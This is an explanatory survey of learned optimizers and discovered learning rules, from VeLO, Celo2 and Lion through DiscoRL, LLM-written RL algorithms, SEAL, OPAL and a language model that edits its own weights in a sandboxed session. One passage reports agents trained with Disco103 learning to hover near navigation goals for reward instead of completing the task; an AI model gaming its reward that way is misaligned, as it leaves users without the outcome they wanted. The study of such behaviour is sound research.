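If d is 2 and m is 0, the weight falls by 0.002. Raising m to about 700 doubles the change. The same small network updates each weight separately, so it can train a network of any size.

To train the optimizer, the outer loop picks a task and uses the optimizer to train a new network on it, often for thousands of steps. The optimizer's own loss is the network's average loss during the run or its loss at the end. The outer loop must then determine how each of the optimizer's weights affected that loss.

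### Why long runs cause trouble

The earlier one-weight network, with input 2 and correct answer 6, shows why this is difficult. Suppose the outer loop has to learn only the learning rate. Each step multiplies the network's error by 1 − 8 × the learning rate, which is 0.2 for a rate of 0.1 and −1.4 for a rate of 0.3. After ten steps, the meta-gradient, which is the slope of the final loss with respect to the learning rate, is about −0.0000000001 for a rate of 0.1 and 1.5 million for a rate of 0.3. The first is too small to be useful, and the second is so large that following it would change the learning rate far too much. Both problems get worse when training runs for thousands of steps.

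Truncation cuts a long run into short segments and updates the optimizer after each one. This keeps the calculation manageable but biases it, because a short segment does not include the later effects of a change. The bias favours fast early progress, as short training runs do in architecture search.

Evolution strategies compare the losses of slightly changed copies of the optimizer, so they don't need to backpropagate through the training run. Averaging over many copies smooths out the extreme slopes in the loss. However, the basic method needs a complete training run for every comparison.

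Persistent evolution strategies, which Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, also work with short segments. The network keeps training from one segment to the next, and the method adds up the random changes made to the optimizer's weights. If the method raises one weight by 0.1 in the first segment and lowers it by 0.05 in the second, it multiplies the second segment's loss by the total, 0.05. Including the first change, which affected the network's starting point in the second segment, removes the bias from truncation. Moudgil and colleagues used segments of 50 steps, so a 2,000-step run gave them 40 updates to the optimizer instead of one.

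Noise remains even after the bias is removed. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that small errors in the updates accumulate, so training tends to diverge late in a run. Most methods also start every run from a new random network, so the optimizer is trained far more on the beginning of a run than on the end. Their method, ELO, saves a network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts most later runs from there. On its own, this made training unstable, so ELO first trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or another hand-designed optimizer, then gradually removes that guidance.

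### VeLO: learning from thousands of tasks

The largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer was *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which Google researchers trained on a huge variety of small tasks. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), which Moudgil and colleagues estimate was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

VeLO uses a larger network to generate the weights of tiny networks, which then update the individual weights of the model being trained. The larger network takes as input information about each weight matrix as a whole, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. This lets VeLO adapt its update rule to each part of a model without running a large network for every weight.

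VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. It did much worse outside the range of its training, falling behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable, and the optimizer Adafactor did better without any tuning. In one robot-control test, the robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

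*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five standard optimizers at their default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task and the lowest validation loss on only one other. It also needed to be told the number of training steps in advance. Giving it 75% of the full number helped it reach the training target on one task but made it miss the target on another, so VeLO still needed tuning.

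Rezk and colleagues' speed results are more mixed than their conclusion that VeLO "does not provide faster training." On a scale where 1 means fastest on every task, VeLO scored 0.19 for reaching training targets and Adam scored 1.00. For reaching validation targets within a time limit, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best standard optimizer scored 0.49. The researchers suggest that VeLO benefited from running fewer steps, which reduced overfitting. That may be right, but better validation results are still useful to someone training a model.

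### Celo2: a few hours of training

Celo2, from February 2026, needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of training. Moudgil and colleagues trained it on four image-classification tasks, using images of just 8 × 8 pixels. Its main change is to normalize the updates. Celo2 divides all the proposed changes for a weight matrix by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. For example, changes of 3 and 4 become about 0.85 and 1.13, and so do changes of 300 and 400. The network determines only how the changes compare with one another, and a person chooses the overall learning rate.

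Normalization prevents the network from learning step sizes that suit tiny models but fail on large ones. On a language model with 30 million weights, it reduced the loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Rescaling the weights of the training tasks by random factors had a larger effect, since omitting it raised the loss to 4.417.

The full version of Celo2 also borrows heavily from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon takes the running average of the gradient for a weight matrix and makes its effect about equally strong in every direction. For example, it turns [[10, 0], [0, 0.1]] into roughly [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Celo2 does the same to the weight changes its network outputs. It uses AdamW for some weights, including those that represent individual tokens.

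Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train an image classifier about 30,000 times larger than the networks it had been trained on, for 25 times as many steps. Celo2 did better than tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also remained stable and outperformed tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its training networks. On three Atari games, it only matched AdamW.

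Celo2 compares less favourably with Muon. On a language model with 124 million weights, standard Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.368 and Muon with 3.356. When Celo2 used the same scaling factor as Muon for its updates, their final losses differed by only 0.0005. That version differs from Muon only in using a learned network instead of a running average. The learned network lowered the loss for most of the run but made almost no difference at the end.

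### What later tests of Celo2 found

Huang and colleagues retested Celo2 in July 2026, though not fully independently, since the two papers share an author. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 75.86% accuracy when trained with Celo2 and 74.03% with AdamW. The two optimizers performed equally well on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. A version of Celo2 trained with ELO beat AdamW on both image networks and beat Muon on two small language models. On the model with 1.3 billion weights, however, Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimizers adapt less well to changes in model size than strong hand-designed ones.

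An independent comparison had less favorable results. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) tested several optimizers on 12 small tasks in October. Their own learned optimizer stores averages of past gradients from different periods and learns how to mix them.

| Test | Default Adam | VeLO | Celo2 | Choi and colleagues' optimizer |
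|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, a language model (loss) | 3.781 | 3.846 | 5.162 | 3.462 |
| GPT-Tiny, a language model (loss) | 4.285 | 4.229 | 4.540 | 4.280 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | 25.36% | 35.20% | 15.88% | 31.15% |
| Nine graph tasks (average accuracy) | 73.78% | 75.38% | 74.49% | 76.44% |
| Overall gain over Adam | | 4.46% | −6.01% | 5.32% |

The older VeLO, which required far more compute, did much better here than Celo2. One likely reason is that Choi and colleagues used the recommended configuration for Celo2, whereas Moudgil and colleagues searched for a good learning rate on each task. The best rate for their largest language model was about a twentieth of the best rate for their smallest. A poorly chosen rate could therefore hide a good update rule, but having to tune the rate also means that Celo2 does not remove one of the main chores in training a network.

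Choi and colleagues' optimizer took less than one GPU-hour to train, but its results on larger models are inconclusive. On BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, it tied with Adam at a loss of 7.410. That is about twice the loss of BERT-Tiny, so neither optimizer seems to have trained the larger model well.

### Lion: an optimizer people can read

A search can also look for a formula instead of training a network. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published Lion in 2023 after an evolutionary search over short programs that started from AdamW. They simplified the winning program by hand. Apart from shrinking the weights slightly, as AdamW does, its update is:

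new weight = old weight − learning rate × sign(0.9 × average gradient + 0.1 × current gradient)

The sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With an average gradient of 0.5 and a current gradient of −1, the sum is 0.35, so the weight falls by the learning rate. If the current gradient is −100, the sum is −9.55 and the weight rises by the same amount. Lion uses only the sign of the sum, so one extreme gradient cannot cause a huge change.

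Lion keeps one running average per weight, while Adam keeps two. Lion also has no network to run at every step, and people can see what it does. Samanta and Williamson (2025), in *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics*, criticize learned optimizers because their internal states make it hard to tell why their behaviour changes. A simple formula, however, has fewer ways to adapt to different tasks. Neither Lion nor Celo2 changes its own rule after deployment, unlike agents that rewrite an optimizer mid-run.

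### Why people still use AdamW and Muon

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote that hand-designed optimizers still dominated in practice. The companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish their training methods, so some may use learned optimizers privately. But the public evidence gives them little reason to switch. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a version of Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, to train Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion weights. The largest model in the Celo2 and ELO tests was several hundred times smaller, and Muon performed best on that model in the ELO comparison.

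A new optimizer also has to improve training enough to make up for any extra memory and time it needs. Celo2 needs memory for about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam. For a model with 1.3 billion weights stored at full precision, that is about 26 gigabytes instead of 16. Celo2's runtime was also about 1.3 times Adam's, mostly because of the step it borrows from Muon. A version without that step runs as fast as Adam but trains models less well.

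Reliability probably matters most. A large training run can cost millions of dollars, and engineers know how AdamW tends to fail and which settings to adjust. A learned optimizer that is a little better on average but sometimes diverges would be a bad choice for such a run. Learned optimizers are easier to justify for small and medium-sized models, where a failed run is cheap and any time saved is still useful.

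### Can learned optimizers train themselves?

Training a learned optimizer is itself an optimization problem, and people normally use Adam to solve it. A good enough learned optimizer could replace Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported using a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch. But the finished optimizer had itself been trained with Adam, and it did not improve while training the new ones.

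Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam entirely. They started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random and let them train one another:

- An optimizer from the population trains ordinary networks on a variety of tasks.
- Another member of the population uses the results to update that optimizer's weights.
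- About every three hours, the surrounding program compares two optimizers on 100 tasks. It keeps the better one's weights, along with the choice of optimizer that was training it.
- Half of the time, the program then assigns a different member of the population as the trainer.

At first, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because random optimizers were training other random optimizers. After several days, some matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster because better optimizers were training them, and eventually beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours.

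Here, one improvement made the next one easier, which is rare among the systems described so far. But Metz and colleagues measured the gains on the same distribution of tasks they used for training, so the results do not show how well the optimizers would work on other kinds of tasks. They also did not repeat the experiment with Adam as the trainer, which would have shown whether self-training was faster. People still chose the optimizers' architecture, the tasks and the selection rules, none of which the optimizers could change.

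The feedback loop has not worked for stronger optimizers. In 2022, Metz and colleagues tried to use the finished VeLO to train a new copy of itself on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training soon diverged. VeLO did manage to train an older, simpler type of learned optimizer, which matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO had learned on. Four years later, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to train their learned optimizer.

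## Can a discovered reinforcement-learning rule beat those people designed?

A learned optimizer turns gradients into weight changes, but people still choose the loss that produces those gradients. That choice is especially difficult in reinforcement learning, where nobody gives the network correct answers. An agent, such as a program playing a video game, observes its situation, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action, and training changes the policy so the agent collects more reward over time. The learning rule must specify what the agent predicts about its future and how rewards and predictions change the policy.

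Most hand-designed rules make the agent predict its future reward, or value. For example, an agent might expect 2 points from its current position. If it then moves left, earns 1 point and expects 3 more from its new position, the rule raises the earlier prediction from 2 toward 4. Correcting one prediction with a later one is called bootstrapping. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, learns a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. PPO, another standard algorithm, changes the policy directly. It makes actions that went better than expected more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update.

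### How DiscoRL finds a rule

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a learning rule in which a neural network determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. Training the rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), produced an alternative to the value function and a new way of bootstrapping. LPG was trained only on toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari games.

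DiscoRL applies the idea on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature*. Each agent outputs a policy and also long lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, serves as the learning rule:

- A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment, and the system records their actions, rewards and outputs.
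- From this record, the meta-network calculates targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that each agent should have produced.
- Each agent takes gradient steps that move its outputs toward the targets.
- The system measures how well the updated agents perform. It then calculates a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that its targets lead to more reward.

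Suppose an agent moves left or right with equal probability, and only moving left earns a point. The meta-network sets a target of 70% for left, and the agent moves halfway there, to 60%. Its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 points. A target of 80% would have raised it to 0.65, so the meta-gradient raises the target. For another agent, only moving right earns a point, so the meta-gradient lowers the target for left. The meta-network can help both agents only by making its targets depend on their rewards, so training it on both starts to produce a learning rule.

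The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The system replaces each agent with a new one after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule is trained on both new and experienced agents. The meta-network's inputs are actions, rewards and the agents' outputs, not the game screen. It can therefore train agents whose observations and actions differ from those used in discovery.

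People still designed part of the rule. Agents also learn a conventional value prediction with a hand-written loss, and people chose the structure of the meta-network. The meta-network's weights stay fixed after discovery.

Oh and colleagues found that the unnamed predictions carried information about events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability across actions. An ordinary value prediction adds up expected rewards but does not predict changes in entropy. The discovery process had therefore found useful things to predict that its designers had not specified.

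### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues discovered their first main rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it on the same games had an interquartile mean of 13.86, which is the average of the middle half of the scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. This beat every published rule, including MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game.

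The Atari score is weak evidence of generality because Disco57 was discovered using those games. The comparison is still reasonably fair, since researchers spent years developing the competing algorithms on Atari too. ProcGen is a better test because Disco57 had never trained on it, and it also beat the published methods there, including MuZero and PPO. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complex dungeon game.

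The discovery set for Disco103 also included 16 ProcGen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks from DMLab. Disco103 performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human-level performance on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Neither game was in the discovery set, so a wider range of training environments seems to have produced a more general rule. Disco103's improvement on ProcGen is not evidence of this, because its discovery set included ProcGen games.

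Discovery took a lot of compute, but not an extraordinary amount. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, three times the 200 million used to train one agent in the published Atari tests. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 170 core-months, far less than training VeLO took.

### Smaller agents and changing conditions

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers could test it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used Disco103 to train much smaller agents for 4 million steps. The Atari agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images. Gaspard also ran a small version of the discovery procedure from scratch, using 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks.

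| Task (average score; higher is better) | Gaspard's rule before discovery | Gaspard's rule after discovery | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

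DQN, by then 11 years old, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. Oh and colleagues had used larger agents, images and far more training, so this result is compatible with theirs in *Nature*. It shows that a rule can lead on a major benchmark and still be a poor choice for a small problem. Gaspard's own rule outperformed its untrained version on all six tasks but never matched DQN. Its discovery used about 616 GPU-hours and only 225 million steps of agent experience, so it is unclear whether the random games or the short training held it back.

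Disco103's weights are frozen, but it has an internal memory that builds up as an agent learns. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. With the memory intact, agents learned well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which is a limited form of learning how to learn during use.

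Luo also reversed the controls of Catch partway through training. Disco103's average score after the switch was 0.516 higher than DQN's, but mostly because DQN had stored more old experience, which was now misleading. When both systems could store the same amount, DQN led by 0.090, and when Luo cleared the stored experience at the switch, DQN led by 0.315.

### Learning alongside other agents

Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 using agents that learned alone. Learning is harder with a partner that is also learning, because the partner's behaviour keeps changing. In November 2026, Luo and Li's *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. They first tested Disco103 without adapting it, running each of three simple multi-agent games eight times. Its average score was lower than MAPPO's in all 24 runs.

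Longer training gave a more complicated result. In a navigation task, agents have to reach their assigned goals together. Disco103 was far behind after about 131,000 steps, but by about one million steps its teams earned slightly more reward than MAPPO's, 1.83 against 1.74. They were still much worse at finishing the task:

| Navigation after about one million steps | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
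| Team reward | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Task completed with training partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Task completed with unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |

Luo and Li explain that teams trained with Disco103 learned to get close to the goals, which earns reward, instead of completing the task. MAPPO was clearly better at completing it, which is probably what a user would care about.

Disco103 did better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO's scored 2.99. MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with, but did worse with new ones because they had learned rigid habits and often got in the way.

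A team's score also doesn't always show what each agent has learned. After the shorter navigation training, teams trained with Disco103 scored 1.07 higher on average than before. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than two untrained agents. Nearly all of the improvement depended on the partner's learning.

Luo and Li then tried to improve the rule itself by continuing its training in two-agent versions of navigation and Overcooked. They compared two kinds of adapted rule with the original under two training conditions in each task. The extra training did not reliably improve the rule. With unfamiliar partners, the original had the best average in three of the four comparisons, though some differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

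### Which kinds of discovered rule generalize?

DiscoRL stores its rule in the weights of a neural network, but a rule can also be a formula or a short program. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding rules, including training neural networks and having a language model, o3-mini, write code. It tested the rules both on the environments used in the search and on new ones.

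One experiment replaced the part of PPO that limits changes to the policy, using either a neural network or versions proposed by a language model. The language model's versions did worse than the network on the environments used in the search but better on new ones. This is not surprising, since the language model started from PPO and changed it only a little. People can also simplify a discovered network themselves. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) studied a network that limits policy changes and used the findings to write a formula.

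The language model had more trouble with complicated rules. Goldie and colleagues asked it to write an optimizer that used about 20 kinds of information, including how long training had lasted and whether parts of the network had become inactive. In one version, its programs failed badly. In another, its best program was almost the same as Adam, and it did better on new environments than a learned optimizer that had overfitted to its training games.

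These results are limited because the language model's programs used learning rates tuned for each environment, and because Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once. They recommend language models for simple rules that have a good starting point, and neural networks for rules with many inputs. They could not test a language model on LPG because no existing rule was a suitable starting point for its unnamed predictions, and DiscoRL would pose the same problem.

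### Rules written by language models

Newer language models can write more ambitious rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to mutate and combine complete update rules in an evolutionary search. To encourage new ideas, they banned several standard techniques, including bootstrapped value predictions. They trained agents with each candidate rule five times in each of five environments. A search of ten generations took about 300 hours on four GPUs.

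The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Sygkounas and colleagues tested them on ten tasks, including five that the search had not used. One beat every hand-designed baseline on three tasks, tied with the best on two and fell short of it on five. The other won on two, tied on two and fell short on six. Both beat PPO on Swimmer, scoring 219.8 and 247.5 against its 95.0, but on Walker2d they scored only 1,298 and 1,604, against 4,595 for SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous movement.

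Even these results somewhat overstate how well the new rules perform. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' settings on the test tasks and reported the best score reached at any point in training, although agents often got worse afterwards. The researchers also acknowledge that the rules recombine known mechanisms. The rules may still be useful, but the search has not yet found a fundamentally new way to learn.

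In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had more success with a narrower problem. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits code, to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of these algorithms tracks regret, which is how much better each alternative action would have been. The researchers measured success by exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against the resulting strategy.

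The search used four training games, and Li and colleagues tested the best regret-based algorithm on those and 14 test games. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest, but it was more complicated than necessary. When Li and colleagues kept only its three most important ideas, exploitability was typically about six times higher on the training games but about 24% lower on the test games. The language model's algorithm contained useful ideas, but its other details suited only the training games.

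### Do discovered rules train frontier language models?

No public evidence shows that any company has used a discovered reinforcement-learning rule to train a frontier language model, though some may have done so privately. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives PPO and GRPO, both designed by people, as examples of modern post-training methods.

GRPO has a language model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. GRPO scales these differences, then uses them to change the model's weights.

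In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used agents running Gemini 3 Pro to search for better versions of GRPO. They tested GRPO and 63 variants by using each to train a mathematical language model with 1.5 billion weights. The best variant, which changed how GRPO scales rare successes, raised the weighted average score on six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

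Most of that gain came from the 2025 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. The share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. That is five more problems, and they account for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. On the three largest tests, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on one and fell slightly on the other two. Xia and colleagues also used the weighted average to guide the search, so it was not a held-out measure.

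*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) searched for a new version of a smaller part of GRPO, the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Both projects changed parts of a rule that people had written, rather than replacing the whole rule with a network like DiscoRL's.

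## Can language models rewrite weights and training procedures, including their own?

Language models can already rewrite both weights and training procedures, though only to a limited extent. In SEAL (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the data for its own further training. In OPAL (*Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrites another network's optimizer while that network trains. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edits its own weights directly, without any training.

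| | SEAL | OPAL | Self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the language model writes | Training text and settings | Optimizer code and diagnostics | Code that changes weights |
| Whose weights change | Its own | Another network's | Its own |
| What calculates the changes | Gradient descent | The agent's optimizer code, using gradients | The model's code, without gradients |
| When | After a new text or task arrives | During one training run | In a session of a few hours |

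### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Fine-tuning a language model on a short text teaches it little. Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Without seeing the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on each passage raised this to only 33.5%.

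SEAL trains the model to turn a passage into better training material, called a self-edit. Zweiger told MIT News that the aim was for the model to learn to make "the best kind of study sheet". The process has an inner and an outer loop:

- The model reads a passage and lists its implications. From "the bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", it might write "work on the bridge began in about 1924".
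- The surrounding program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and these statements. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that trains small added matrices instead of all the original weights.
- The copy answers questions without seeing the passage.
- The program compares several self-edits for each passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like it.

The model learns facts in the inner loop and learns to write useful training data in the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop, each with 50 passages. They then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

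| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Of the improvement from 33.5% to 47.0%, 6.2 points came from adding implications written by the original model and 7.3 from training the model to write better ones (the outer loop). With 200 passages together, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. Still, a fairly small model learned to produce training data about as useful as GPT-4.1's, although GPT-4.1 had no special training for this task.

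A self-edit can also specify training settings. In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose its learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which rotations or reflections of the examples to train on. The tasks were puzzles from ARC, in which a model must infer a rule from a few grids. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. With a configuration designed by people, the model solved all eight. The result shows that a model can learn to choose training settings, but it is weak evidence of how well the model solves ARC puzzles in general.

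### Forgetting, cost and the choice of instructions

Unlike fast weights, which disappear at the end of a text, SEAL's changes are meant to last, so they risk making the model forget what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL's reward depends only on the new passage, so the outer loop does not penalize self-edits that damage older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty to the reward.

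SEAL is also slow to train, because the program has to fine-tune and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the program scored them one at a time. Training also requires questions with known answers for every passage, which most new documents don't have.

People also choose the instruction that tells the model what kind of self-edit to write. Cheong, Cong and colleagues' *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let a model write this instruction and choose the training settings. It compared the results with those from two of SEAL's original instructions, on 200 passages that the outer loop had not used.

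| Instruction | Before the outer loop | Best result | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written: list implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| Model-written | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model-written, with examples of good and bad instructions | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The 4.4% came from a learning rate that was far too high. The model soon corrected this, but its instructions then became almost identical to one another. They combined paraphrases with implications, much like the human-written examples it had seen, and none did better than the best two of those examples.

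The outer loop also lowered the best instruction's accuracy by almost ten points. Cheong and colleagues suggest that it gradually trained the model to write shorter passages that left out facts. Their experiment used a different model, Qwen3-8B, and left the original passage out of the training data, so it is not a direct replication of SEAL. But it shows that SEAL's outer loop can fail under different conditions. It also shows that the choice of instruction can matter more than the training, since the two human-written instructions already differed by 30 points before any outer loop.

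### OPAL: rewriting an optimizer during training

SEAL can change the learning rate, but people still choose the formula that updates the weights. In OPAL, released in October 2026, an agent can replace that formula. The agent, which runs Claude Opus 5.5, controls two programs while another network trains:

- The diagnostic program measures whatever the agent asks for, such as the size of the gradients in each part of the network.
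- The update program calculates every change to the network's weights.

The agent reads the measurements and can rewrite either program, and the new code replaces the old code a little later in the same run. Learned optimizers must first be trained on many tasks, while OPAL relies on the language model's existing knowledge of optimization.

The earlier one-weight network shows the kind of evidence the agent uses. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves w from 1 to 4.2, past its target of 3. The slope changes from −16 to 9.6, and the change of sign suggests that the step was too large. In one image generator, the agent compared successive gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite ones. One part of the network had a value of about −0.22, so the agent halved that part's learning rate.

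The agent also switched one matrix in a language model to a more precise number format after noticing a rounding problem. Some of the matrix's weights were about 15, where the original format could only represent steps of 0.0625, so a change of 0.01 would have been lost.

### Does OPAL beat a well-tuned recipe?

Bai and colleagues trained a small language model on Amharic text. They measured how many bits it needed to encode each sentence of a separate test set. Fewer bits mean better predictions.

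| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Best fixed recipe after trying other learning rates | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that better recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL improved on the official recipe by 2.37 bits, but a fixed recipe with a learning rate 20 times higher improved on it by 2.59 bits. When OPAL started from this stronger recipe, it gained only 0.16 bits, or about 0.2%. The official recipe had not been tuned for Amharic, so most of OPAL's first gain was probably due to a poor starting point.

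Bai and colleagues found the better recipe by trying four learning rates, each in a complete training run, while OPAL came close to it in one run. A researcher who can do only one run might therefore reasonably prefer OPAL. Its advantage was smaller on a language-model benchmark whose recipes many people had already tuned.

OPAL also improved two image generators as measured by FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). One generator's FID fell from 2.18 to 1.83 and the other's from 3.39 to 3.19. The second generator's official recipe already used a version of Muon, so the agent could not gain simply by switching from AdamW to Muon.

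### Learning from corrupted data

One OPAL experiment tested how the agent would handle a problem that nobody had told it about. Bai and colleagues trained an image classifier and, during four periods, replaced its data with random images and labels. The first two periods lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. The agent tried several defences and eventually wrote code to hold back any batch with an unusually high loss. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third period and not at all in the fourth. Ordinary optimizers with standard protections lost 28 to 76 points each time.

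The agent therefore improved the training procedure in response to earlier failures in the same run. However, all four periods contained the same kind of corruption, and an engineer who expected it could have written a similar filter in advance. Such a filter might also discard difficult but valid examples on other tasks.

OPAL is cheap compared with the training it supervises. For one of the image generators, about 100 decisions cost $6.42, while the GPUs cost about $510. Training takes 1.3 to 4.4 times as long if it pauses for each of the agent's decisions, but 1% to 14% longer if it continues in the meantime. The current version does not yet support models whose weights are split across many GPUs.

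Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once and a few three times, so a difference as small as 0.16 bits could easily be due to chance, especially since the agent may make different decisions in every run. OPAL can improve the training of another network, but the agent does not get better at supervising the next one, because it keeps no memory of earlier runs and its own weights do not change.

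### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues went further in November 2026 by giving Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights. The model works in a session:

- The surrounding program first gives it graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics, including which answers ran out of tokens.
- In each turn, the model can write Python code that reads or changes weights, run itself on practice problems, or read its hidden states, the numbers that its layers produce as it works.
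- It may run code 200 times and request 20 test runs or readings of its hidden states.
- At the end, it submits its edit or withdraws it.

The Python environment blocks gradient calculations and optimizers, so the model cannot train itself by gradient descent. It still improves a copy of itself through trial and error, using test scores to decide which edits to keep. The edits affect only this copy, so the model planning them keeps its original weights throughout the session.

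To judge an edit, the model can request a paired test. The original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the program counts the answers that changed. In one test of 117 answers, 14 were correct only with the edit and 4 only without it, a net gain of 10, or 8.5 percentage points. The same seed does not always produce the same answer, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

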